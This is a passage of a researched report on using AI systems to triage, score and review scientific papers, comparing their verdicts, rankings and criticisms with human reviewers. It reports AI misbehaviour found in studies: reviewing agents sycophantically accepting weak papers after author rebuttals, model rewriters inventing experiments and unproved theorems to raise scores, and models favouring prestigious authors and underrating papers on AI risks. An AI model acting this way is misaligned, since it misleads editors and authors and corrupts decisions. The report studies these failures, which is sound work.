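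Boos's design for a health sciences journal gives the AI system more power. Three models score each paper from 1 to 5 on its methods, statistics, clarity and citations. A paper goes on to three human reviewers if its average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. Otherwise it goes back to its authors with comments. The reviewers know that the paper passed but never see the scores, which protects them from anchoring. A human editor makes the final decision.

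By default, the models can't reject a paper for good. Authors can agree in advance to let them, and then a paper fails if two of the three models score it below 3.5 on the same criterion. Boos presents this as a benefit to authors, since no person sees the failed version or holds it against them later. But the rule is strict. A paper with top marks for everything else would fail if two models gave its clarity a 3, which the rubric describes as "understandable with effort".

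The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says that reviewers and editors must not use generative AI to produce reviews or publication decisions. Boos argues that a triage score is neither. This is plausible if the score only determines what happens next, but hard to defend if the models can reject a paper on their own. In a test that Boos cites, on 200 manuscripts about transplantation, the best of five open models put only 35% in the right quarter by journal quality, compared with about 25% for guessing.

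*SE Journals in 2036* (2026), an imagined history of software engineering journals, limits machine triage to compliance checks, which don't require an AI verdict on the paper. For example, a submission's analysis scripts must run successfully before an expert reads it.

A research funder already acts on AI predictions of success. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses three AI models, trained on its past applications, to flag biomedical proposals with little chance of funding. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, describe the output as a recommendation to a human overseer. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for one round:

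| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the models | 122 |
| Reinstated by two human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected without specialist review | 76 |
| Sent to specialist reviewers | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

The two people overruled 38% of the flags, so they weren't just approving whatever the models suggested. The high rate also suggests that using the models without them would have done real damage. The foundation avoided 11% of its specialist reviews. It is hard to tell whether it lost any good proposals, because no specialist assessed the 76. About 5% of the reviewed proposals won funding, so even 76 proposals picked at random would have contained only about four winners.

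Science|Business reports that the foundation's own evaluators are sceptical of the system. It points out that the models compare a proposal's language with that of earlier proposals and can't explain their choices. In 2025, the foundation was planning a project to make the algorithm's decisions explainable.

Another difficulty, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group, is that the decisive choices in a competitive funding round often concern mid-range proposals. Supporters of triage can agree, since they want experts to spend their time on those proposals. But the AI system first has to separate them from the strongest and weakest, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the scores in fully AI-generated reviews clustered together. If a system rates nearly every proposal as average, experts still have to read nearly all of them.

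Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI, the United Kingdom's main research funder, is opening up data on as many as 2,000 proposals for tests of this kind. Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes one project to test AI as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer and a summariser of the other reviews. Its researchers can compare the results with real funding decisions, including rejections, without putting any applicant at risk.

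### AI members of the panel

An AI system might correctly report that a proof has a gap, that a paper omits two important comparisons and that earlier work contains half of the result. Someone then has to decide how much each problem matters. Supporters of AI ratings ask why a venue that trusts the system to find and explain the problems should leave that decision to an area chair who has 14 papers and much less time.

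One answer is that finding problems and weighing them are different abilities. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that altered 133 accepted papers. Some edits destroyed the support for a scientific claim, while others left the science intact. Automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edits, so those systems' scores, at least, did not reflect the papers' soundness. This gives venues a reason to test a system's ratings separately, even if it is good at finding problems.

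ReviewerToo tries to base the rating on the findings. One AI agent searches the literature. Several others review the paper in different roles, such as a theorist, an empiricist and a reviewer focused on clear explanation. Each must support its judgements with passages from the paper or the literature, then recommend a decision. Another agent writes a reply on the authors' behalf. A final agent, acting as area chair, checks the reviewers' claims, discards unsupported ones, weights the rest by importance and recommends a decision.

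The final agent matched ICLR's decisions nearly as often as the average human reviewer did. Even so, Sahu and colleagues would leave complex judgements to experts, because the system was weak at assessing theoretical contributions and new methods. The panel is also less varied than it looks, because a single model played all the roles in the experiments and its blind spots could affect every review.

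AI reviews with ratings (role 3.5) could also be used alongside human reviews. Jayaram and colleagues mention a panel in which two of the four reviews come from AI. Google's own tool does not yet rate papers.

*NEJM AI* has gone further with its Fast Track, promising authors a decision within seven days. The editors use two AI reviews, one from GPT-5 and one from Gemini 2.5, alongside a human editor's review, and no outside experts take part. The first two papers reported randomised trials of software that drafts doctors' notes from their conversations with patients. The human and AI reviews agreed, and the editorial board accepted both papers after discussing them. The journal has published the prompts and the AI reviews.

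AI thus replaced the outside reviewers, but people still made the decisions. The trial showed that this can be quick, but it showed little about whether the AI reviewers would have stopped a bad paper, since the editors had invited preprints they already expected to succeed. Hoch thinks review needs at least two human experts. One person rarely knows both the subject and the methods well enough, and a second can catch the first one's bias or conflict of interest. *NEJM AI*'s board discussion provides some of this protection, but a large conference would find it hard to hold one for every paper.

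### Publishing without human reviewers

Jayaram and colleagues suggest starting full automation where the stakes are lower. They imagine a repository called "AIrXiv" that hosts only papers vetted by an AI agent. Authors would answer the agent's criticisms point by point and revise their papers over several rounds. A paper that got through many rounds would receive a high confidence rating. Publication there would count for more than an ordinary preprint but less than acceptance at a venue with human reviewers.

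This is probably the safest way to try out AI decisions. If the agent rejected a paper, its authors could still submit it to a conventional journal. Researchers could also check over the years whether the papers the agent rated highly held up better than the rest.

But many rounds of feedback also teach authors how to raise the agent's ratings. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which papers were repeatedly rewritten in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the evidence. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and the reviewer sometimes stopped criticizing limitations that were still there. A high confidence rating could therefore mean that a paper is sound or that its authors have learned how to get a high rating. *Fighting Fire with Fire* suggests that journals which let authors use the AI reviewer before submission could vary its prompts and criteria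 over time. That would make the system harder to game, but papers would no longer all be judged by the same standard.

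## How reliable AI accept-or-reject verdicts are

### Agreement with past decisions

Most tests of AI verdicts run a system on papers that a conference has already judged and count how often its verdicts match the conference's decisions. In one such test, the final agent in ReviewerToo, the panel of AI agents described above, matched ICLR's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 papers from the 2025 conference. The average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

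Sahu and colleagues tested ReviewerToo on a set that included all 213 ICLR papers chosen for talks (orals), all 380 chosen for special mention (spotlights) and 300 ordinary accepted papers (posters). These 893 acceptances made up 45.5% of the set, so a program that always answered "reject" would have scored 54.5%. On the full pool of submissions, it would have scored 68.2%. ReviewerToo's 81.8% accuracy is clearly better than either figure, but its test was probably easier than a real conference, because orals and spotlights made up 66% of the accepted papers in the test and only 16% of those at the conference.

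The panel also did much better than its individual agents, the best three of which scored between 68% and 72%. A simple classifier based only on how often each word appeared in a paper scored 64%.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) have since updated the tests in *LLM-REVal* with models from 2026. Each model played the roles of three reviewers and an area chair for 100 ICLR papers, half of which the conference had accepted. GPT-5.5 matched 80% of the conference's decisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%. The best models could usually tell a clearly good paper from a clearly weak one, but the test left out the borderline papers that committees find hardest. All the rejected papers had official scores of 4 or less, and all the accepted ones had 6 or more.

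A test set that is half accepted papers also understates the share of a system's acceptances that would be mistakes at a selective venue. Suppose a system agrees with the committee on 80% of the papers the committee accepts and 80% of those the committee rejects. ICML accepts 26.6% of submissions. Out of 1,000 submissions, the system would accept about 213 of the 266 papers the committee accepted (0.8 × 266) and 147 of the 734 the committee rejected (0.2 × 734). About 41% of the system's acceptances would be papers the committee had rejected.

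*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports a much larger test on 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions. A paper counted as rejected if its average human score was below 6. None of the AI methods beat the 59.5% accuracy of always answering "reject". The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, and it was given only titles and abstracts.

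Human committees can also do worse than a rule that rejects every paper. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee agreed with the first on 77.0% of papers, while rejecting everything would have produced about 77.3% agreement. When most papers are rejected, that rule achieves high agreement without any skill, and even a useful reviewer may not do better.

An AI system can also act as area chair, using the human reviews to decide whether to accept a paper. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers. GPT-4o recommended accepting 44 of the 107 papers that ICLR had accepted, and no others.

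| Test | Model | Papers | AI agreement with the outcome | Always "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, as a panel | 1,963 | 81.8% | 54.5% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 100, none borderline | 80% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | the same 100 | 78% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | the same 100 | 66% | 50% |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4o, as area chair | 230 | 72.6% | 53.5% |
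| Huang and Zhou | GPT-4o mini, abstracts only | 11,513 | below 59.5% | 59.5% |

GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in these tests, but stronger models have come out since. The weaker models' results in the table provide little evidence of what a venue could achieve today.

### How well AI scores rank papers

Agreement depends on where a venue sets the cutoff between accepting and rejecting. A measure called AUC, for "area under the curve", avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

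Baumann and colleagues calculated the AUC for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that detection software had labelled as fully AI-generated. The AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average score in the AI-written reviews. This means that human scores put about 82 out of 100 pairs of papers in the right order, and AI scores about 71.

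Part of this gap comes from the number of reviews. People wrote almost four-fifths of all the reviews at the conference, so a typical paper's human average rests on more scores than its AI average. Huang and Zhou estimate that only about a third (0.327) of the variation in single ICLR scores reflects differences between papers. If *r* is that share for one reviewer, the share for an average of *k* reviewers is

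*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This gives a reliability of 0.59 for three reviewers, nearly twice that of one. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the 1,850 papers with at least two human reviews and two AI reviews, the AUCs moved closer together, to 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores.

The comparison is also partly circular, because area chairs read these reviews before they decided. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, that alone would make the AI scores predict their decisions less well. The AI-written reviews also came from human reviewers who had let a model write for them, and some of those reviewers may have chosen the score themselves. The comparison is therefore better evidence about outsourced reviews than about an official AI reviewer that a venue has designed and tested.

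The human and AI reviews together reached an AUC of 0.884, higher than the human reviews alone. The AI scores may have added information, but the increase could also have occurred because the average included more reviews and the area chairs had read them all.

A fairer comparison measures one human reviewer's score against the average of the other reviewers' scores. Huang and Zhou found a rank correlation of 0.445 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Their best AI method reached less than half of that, though it had seen only the abstracts.

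Models that read whole papers did better relative to people. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers. AI and human scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.15, but two human reviewers' scores were about as weakly correlated, at 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. GPT-5.1's scores alone had a correlation of 0.26 with human scores. Sixty papers are too few to show that GPT-5.1 was better than a human reviewer, but the weak correlation is not good evidence that it was worse.

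The correlations in *LLM-REVal* are much higher, at 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but leaving out borderline papers raises such figures. Huang and Zhou's simplest method had a correlation of 0.42 on 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of scores, but only 0.20 on the full pool of mostly middling papers, which is what a venue would have to use its AI reviewer on.

New models are also hard to test because ICLR publishes its reviews, and a model may have learned from them during training. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 for this reason. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) chose models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from ICLR 2026 (100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers on similar topics).

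All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but each gave posters and orals the same median score. The median human score rose from 4.0 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals. Human scores had an advantage because they helped decide which papers became orals. Even so, the models' scores would have given a conference almost no help in choosing its orals.

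### Tests against what happened later

Because peer-review decisions are noisy, a better test would be whether AI verdicts predict how papers turn out. Retractions and failed replications would show most directly whether a system can recognise unsound work, but none of these studies uses them. Researchers have instead used citations, which measure attention more than soundness.

Huang and Zhou found that human scores tracked citations better than any of their five AI methods. In one of these methods, GPT-4o mini scored five papers side by side, and its scores correlated with citations even after controlling for the human scores. This method was also the only one that could rank the accepted papers by later citations. These results give some support to the argument that an AI score can be worth adding to a human panel even if it is worse than the human scores.

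Finding exceptional papers seems to be much harder. Huang and Zhou cite a test in which the same model rated how likely papers were to disrupt their field, again from titles and abstracts. Its AUC for identifying the 2% of papers most cited by other ICLR papers was 0.424, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A model designed for the purpose has had more success. *ReviewGuard* (2026) looked at the 1,000 most-cited papers that reviewers had rejected and a venue later published. Its model's ratings tracked the papers' eventual citations more closely than the original human scores did, even for papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. This suggests that a specialised system could help editors find papers that reviewers underrate. But every paper in the test had been rejected, so most of the human scores were probably low and too close together to rank the papers well. The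 test also couldn't show how many bad papers the system would have let in.

### Inflated and bunched scores

In Baumann and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.1 gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, despite instructions to apply "incredibly high standards". The human average was 4.3. On ICLR's scale, a 6 means slightly above the threshold for acceptance, so both models would have accepted the average submission.

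Inflated scores can make an AI system accept too many papers even when the ranking stays the same. Huang and Zhou's simplest method gave a score below 6 to only 0.5% of the submissions that human reviewers scored below 6, so it would have accepted nearly every submission. When they raised the threshold so that the method rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did, its agreement with the human scores rose from 0.004 to 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single human reviewer reached 0.341.

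Inflation is therefore partly a calibration problem, which a venue can correct if it knows roughly what share of papers it will reject. Bunched scores are harder to correct, because moving the threshold can't separate papers with the same score. In the sample of 232 papers, 87 shared the highest score the method gave, so a venue that wanted the best 20 would have had to choose among those 87 some other way.

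GPT-4o had the same problem when Sharma and colleagues had it write whole reviews. It scored nearly every paper between 6 and 7, whatever human reviewers thought of the paper. These scores have little effect if an area chair only uses them to compare papers with one another, but they lift weak papers towards acceptance if the area chair takes them at face value.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that grades the text of reviews on six dimensions, similarly found that human reviews differed clearly between accepted and rejected papers, while AI reviews stayed much the same.

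Reviewers who use an LLM seem to correct most of its score inflation. GPT-4o scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did when the papers had no detectable AI writing, and 2.2 points higher when they had some. Actual reviews that showed signs of LLM use were only about 0.25 points more generous than other reviews in 2024 and 0.63 points more generous in 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers lowered the model's score, asked it to be harsher or used it only to write up their own opinion.

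Not all newer models score too generously. In the test by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same median scores as the human reviewers, 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, and both scored papers accepted as orals lower than the humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were two points higher, and it gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. None of the three models used the top or bottom of the scale. Because Gemini scores higher, a 6 from it means something quite different from a 6 from Claude, and a venue that changes models would have to recalibrate its thresholds.

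The same model can err in opposite directions depending on its task. GPT-4o was far too generous as a reviewer but too strict as an area chair, accepting 19.1% of papers compared with ICLR's 46.5%.

### Which papers AI scores favour

An AI reviewer's scores are easy to correct if they are two points too high for every paper, but much harder to correct if they are too high only for some kinds of paper. Researchers worry most that AI reviewers may score AI-written papers too high.

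Li and colleagues had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. Instead of running experiments, the models made up plausible results, with improvements no larger than those in the matching human paper. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored the AI-written papers higher on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. They would have accepted 56% to 71% of the AI-written papers, compared with 47% to 49% of the human-written ones.

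Human reviewers can't always tell that results are invented either, but they did not share the models' preference for AI-written papers. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, without knowing who or what had written each paper. They chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. These were the most extreme pairs, so the disagreement is probably smaller for the rest.

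Sharma and colleagues give a reason to doubt that AI reviewers favour AI writing as such. Among real ICLR papers, LLM-assisted reviews seemed to give especially high scores to LLM-assisted papers. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and other papers 0.24 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Their explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews score weak papers generously in general, and LLM-assisted papers are more often weak.

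The two results are compatible, since a paper written entirely by an AI system differs from one whose author used AI for some of the text. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a venue, because in both cases an AI reviewer helps weak AI-assisted papers more than it helps good papers, at a time when venues are trying to cope with large numbers of weak AI-assisted submissions.

AI reviewers tend to underrate papers about the failures and risks of AI systems. Li and colleagues paired papers on topics such as bias, attacks and model failures with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the critical papers 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 lower. The researchers speculate that training models to be positive leads them to score negative findings lower. Averaging more AI scores would not remove this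 error, and the underrated papers are among those a field most needs when a fashionable method doesn't work.

AI reviewers can also favour authors from prestigious universities. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models the same 252 ICLR 2025 papers under different invented authors. The score usually stayed the same, but when it changed, it was more often higher for the author from a highly ranked university. GPT-4o mini scored accepted papers higher under the stronger university in 15.3% of comparisons and under the weaker one in 6.2%. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were 25.2% and 7.4%.

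Several models also gave senior researchers higher scores than undergraduates, and all nine favoured authors with 100 publications at leading venues over authors with none. The effects of gender were smaller and inconsistent in direction. Some models gave reasons, and one wrote that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, "so that's a good sign".

These preferences can change decisions. The model QwQ-32B moved 7.9% of accepted papers below the threshold when the title page showed a weaker university, compared with 3.2% when it showed a stronger one. Human reviewers who can see authors' names have a similar bias. A venue can address both biases by hiding the names, as large machine learning conferences already do, so the problem is more serious for journals that show reviewers who wrote the paper. All nine models are old or small by the standards of 2026, and the tests of newer models described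 above did not vary the authors' names.

### Raising the score without improving the research

Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score for about 25 cents. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper to score higher. No person checked the result. Across 60 papers, four sets of instructions and three AI reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Scores rose more often than they fell for every reviewer, and GPT-5.4 was the most effective rewriter. A stronger AI reviewer may be harder to fool, but authors will also be able to use stronger models to rewrite their papers.

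A difference of less than half a point matters for the many papers close to the threshold, though it is not enough to get a bad paper accepted. For those close papers, it is larger than the advantage that Li and colleagues found for AI-written papers. They also tested a milder change by having an LLM polish the prose of human-written papers while keeping the reported results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the papers' average score from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the threshold of 6.

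Some of this may be deserved, since clearer papers are better papers. Neither test examined whether human reviewers would also have preferred the new versions. But the changes that Baumann and colleagues found were mostly in tone. The rewriting added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than it removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust". It also added invented content. Of five papers examined closely, all with scores that had risen by at least a point, one had gained a set of experiments with made-up accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof.

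If a venue relied on AI scores, the harm would go beyond giving a few authors an unfair advantage. Careful authors would have to either rewrite their papers for the AI or lose places to people who did. If everyone rewrote, all scores would rise, and the venue would have more false claims to find.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer by arguing with it. In Sahu and colleagues' experiments, the reviewing agents became less accurate after reading a reply that another agent had written on the authors' behalf. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the score fell from 70.7 to 60.4 for the agent focused on experiments and from 71.9 to 63.6 for the one focused on theory.

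The agents changed mainly by accepting more papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with whoever is talking to them. They tested this only with gpt-oss-120b, and newer models may be less sycophantic.

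## How reliable AI-gathered evidence is

An AI system that is bad at scoring papers may still be good at finding their errors. Two numbers measure this ability. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the system finds, and *precision* is the share of its findings that are right. A system can easily do well on one by doing badly on the other. If it objected to every line, it would find every error, but hardly any of its objections would be right. If it reported only the most blatant mistakes, it would nearly always be right but would miss almost all the other errors.

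### Experts' ratings of AI criticisms

The best evidence on precision comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

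Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same early versions of the papers. The models could open each paper's figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't find the published papers or reviews. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

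The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2. For those that mattered at least a little, they then judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for significance and supported by sufficient evidence.

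| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models scored about the same as that reviewer. But all three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 13.8% were incorrect, compared with 7.7% of the reviewer's.

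That error rate adds up quickly. GPT-5.2 made about four criticisms per paper. If its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that a review of four criticisms contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.862⁴ ≈ 0.45.

An area chair with 14 papers would receive about 56 AI criticisms, of which about eight would be wrong.

The scientists were less impressed when they compared whole reviews, judging GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of papers. The limit of five criticisms, which did not apply to human reviewers, may explain the difference. Many human reviewers also listed small points, such as typos, that could never get the top rating for significance. These lower the share of a reviewer's criticisms that pass all three tests without reducing the number that pass. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed, and GPT-5.2 made 259 (counting a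 criticism twice if two scientists rated it). An author would therefore have learned more from the best human reviewer, but would have had more to read.

The AI reviewers' advantage also depends heavily on significance, the most subjective of the three tests. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time but about significance only 59.9%. The AI criticisms all followed the same layout, so the scientists could probably recognize them, and the rows of quotations may have made them look more important.

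### Problems that only the AI reviewers found

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, nearly the same share as among those that humans had also made. The criticisms only the AI made were somewhat less likely to get the top rating for significance (57.6% compared with 63.5%).

Many of the additions came from work that human reviewers rarely have time for. The scientists wrote 132 comments praising the AI reviews, including 45 about checks of statistics and methods and 28 about reading the code. In a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 noticed that an equation in the text combined two different quantities, one for each direction of electron spin, while the written algorithm multiplied two identical ones. Readers couldn't tell which calculation the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist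 who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted to not looking at code regularly because it takes so long.

AI systems can also assess more of a paper's claims than human reviewers do. According to *Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026), an essay on AI reviewing, Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter used an AI system to extract nearly two million claims from 16,087 manuscripts submitted to the journal *eLife*. The system assessed 92.8% of the claims in an average manuscript, while human reviewers assessed 68.1%. When both assessed the same result, they agreed 81% of the time and openly disagreed only 0.7% of the time. They agreed most about claims that rested on data or citations and least about inference and speculation. Agreement doesn't prove that the AI system was right, since both could have accepted the same false claim. Human reviewers may also skip claims that are obviously fine, so some of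 the extra coverage is probably worth little.

### Typical mistakes

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about claims that something was missing when it was in the paper. The scientists also complained that the three models repeated one another (28) and that their reviews were vague or long-winded (24).

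Claude Opus 4.5 made a criticism of the "missing" kind when reviewing a paper that projected future levels of PM2.5, or fine-particle pollution, in China. The paper used results from CMIP6, a large set of climate models.

| Part of the criticism | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Known CMIP6 PM2.5 bias is not corrected for" |
| Evidence quoted from the paper | "calculated future PM2.5 concentration in China based on empirical formulas" |
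| The AI system's explanation | These models tend to underestimate fine particles in polluted regions such as East Asia, and the paper doesn't discuss a correction |
| The scientist's reply | "This is factually incorrect." Lines 489–496 describe how the authors adjusted the projections to match observations from 2012 to 2017 |

The criticism identifies a real bias and quotes the paper accurately, but a quotation can't show that something is absent from the rest of the paper. Kim and colleagues blame missed details on the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. When the paper and its files exceed that limit, the system summarises what it has read and loses some of the detail.

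Mistakes about a field's norms are harder to refute than factual mistakes. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough of its settings for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN keep that information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. An area chair from another field could check every fact in the criticism and still wrongly conclude that it matters. Someone could also agree with GPT-5.2 and think the norm is bad, but that disagreement would be about the norm rather than the evidence.

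These results may not hold for newer models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three had persisted or become stronger.

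Newer models are sometimes worse reviewers than their predecessors. Kim and colleagues used a benchmark of 78 papers to measure recall, the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that an AI reviewer also makes. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 26.6%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 13.9%, compared with 37.7% for its predecessor. The low scores were partly due to a limit of five criticisms. With a limit of 15, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its precision did not fall. The precision figures need caution, however, because an AI judge assessed the criticisms in place of the scientists. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed 60%.

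### AI reviews for a whole conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAI's 2026 pilot, which tested AI reviews on 22,977 live submissions. OpenAI donated the computing, which cost less than a dollar per paper. In the first phase, the AI reviews appeared alongside at least two human reviews. They were clearly labeled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

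The system first converted each paper from PDF into plain text with mathematical notation, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages, and each stage received the results of the earlier ones. The organisers tested the system afterwards on papers with planted errors. The table compares the share of these errors that the full process found with the share found when the model was asked once for a review.

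| Stage | What the model examined | Errors found with one request | Errors found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Whether the evidence supports the paper's main argument and its claimed advance | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, data and statistics, with the option of running code | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with code | 61% | 76% |
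| Significance | Closely related published work, using web search | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | | 43% | 64% |

After the five stages, the model drafted a review. It then checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual errors, and wrote a final version. Another model screened the final reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The organisers also ran the first stages on 30% of the papers and read some of the results before processing the rest.

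In the test with planted errors, GPT-5.4 made 783 separate alterations to 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and a model judged whether each review identified the alteration. Splitting the work into stages clearly helped, but the system still missed 36% of the errors. The significance stage detected 53% of the errors in its category, but only 45% made it into the final reviews, so a step that makes a review shorter and tidier can also remove something important. It is also unclear how closely model-written errors resemble those that researchers make.

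Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and area chairs, and received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They also scored higher for raising new points (by 0.61) and suggesting improvements to the research design (by 0.49).

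Human reviews did better on the other three measures. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22. They also found slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions in the AI reviews. The pattern was much the same in the *Nature* study, where the AI reviewers found more important issues but also made more mistakes.

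Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, though few reviewers reported that an AI review had changed their evaluation. Among the reviewers and area chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it found something a human would have struggled to catch.

The respondents chose to take part, and people who liked or hated the idea of AI reviews had more reason to answer, so they may not represent the conference. More than half had expected AI reviews to be useful before seeing one. Only 12 responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who most need to know whether they can rely on the reviews. Authors were also more favourable than reviewers, perhaps because a long list of small problems is more useful for improving a paper than for deciding whether to accept it.

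The 320 written comments show the same pattern. The most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Others were that the reviews focused on minor issues and were too long. One author, who otherwise liked the AI review, wrote that it leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". Telling the system to write less would shorten its list of problems, but it would still have to pick out the important ones.

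### Finding fatal errors in proofs

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which Jayaram and colleagues built for authors, has the narrower and harder task of finding errors in mathematics and computer science papers, especially in proofs. Checking a long proof can require more reasoning than a model can do in one run, but running the model many times produces a long list of suspected errors that someone has to check. If each run lists ten suspected errors and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error, a person has to check about 100 entries from ten runs to find, on average, one critical error.

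The tool first splits the paper into coherent sections, such as the theory or the experiments, and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate AI agents check each section in depth. They can see the whole paper, so an agent working on a proof can look up a definition given elsewhere. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems.

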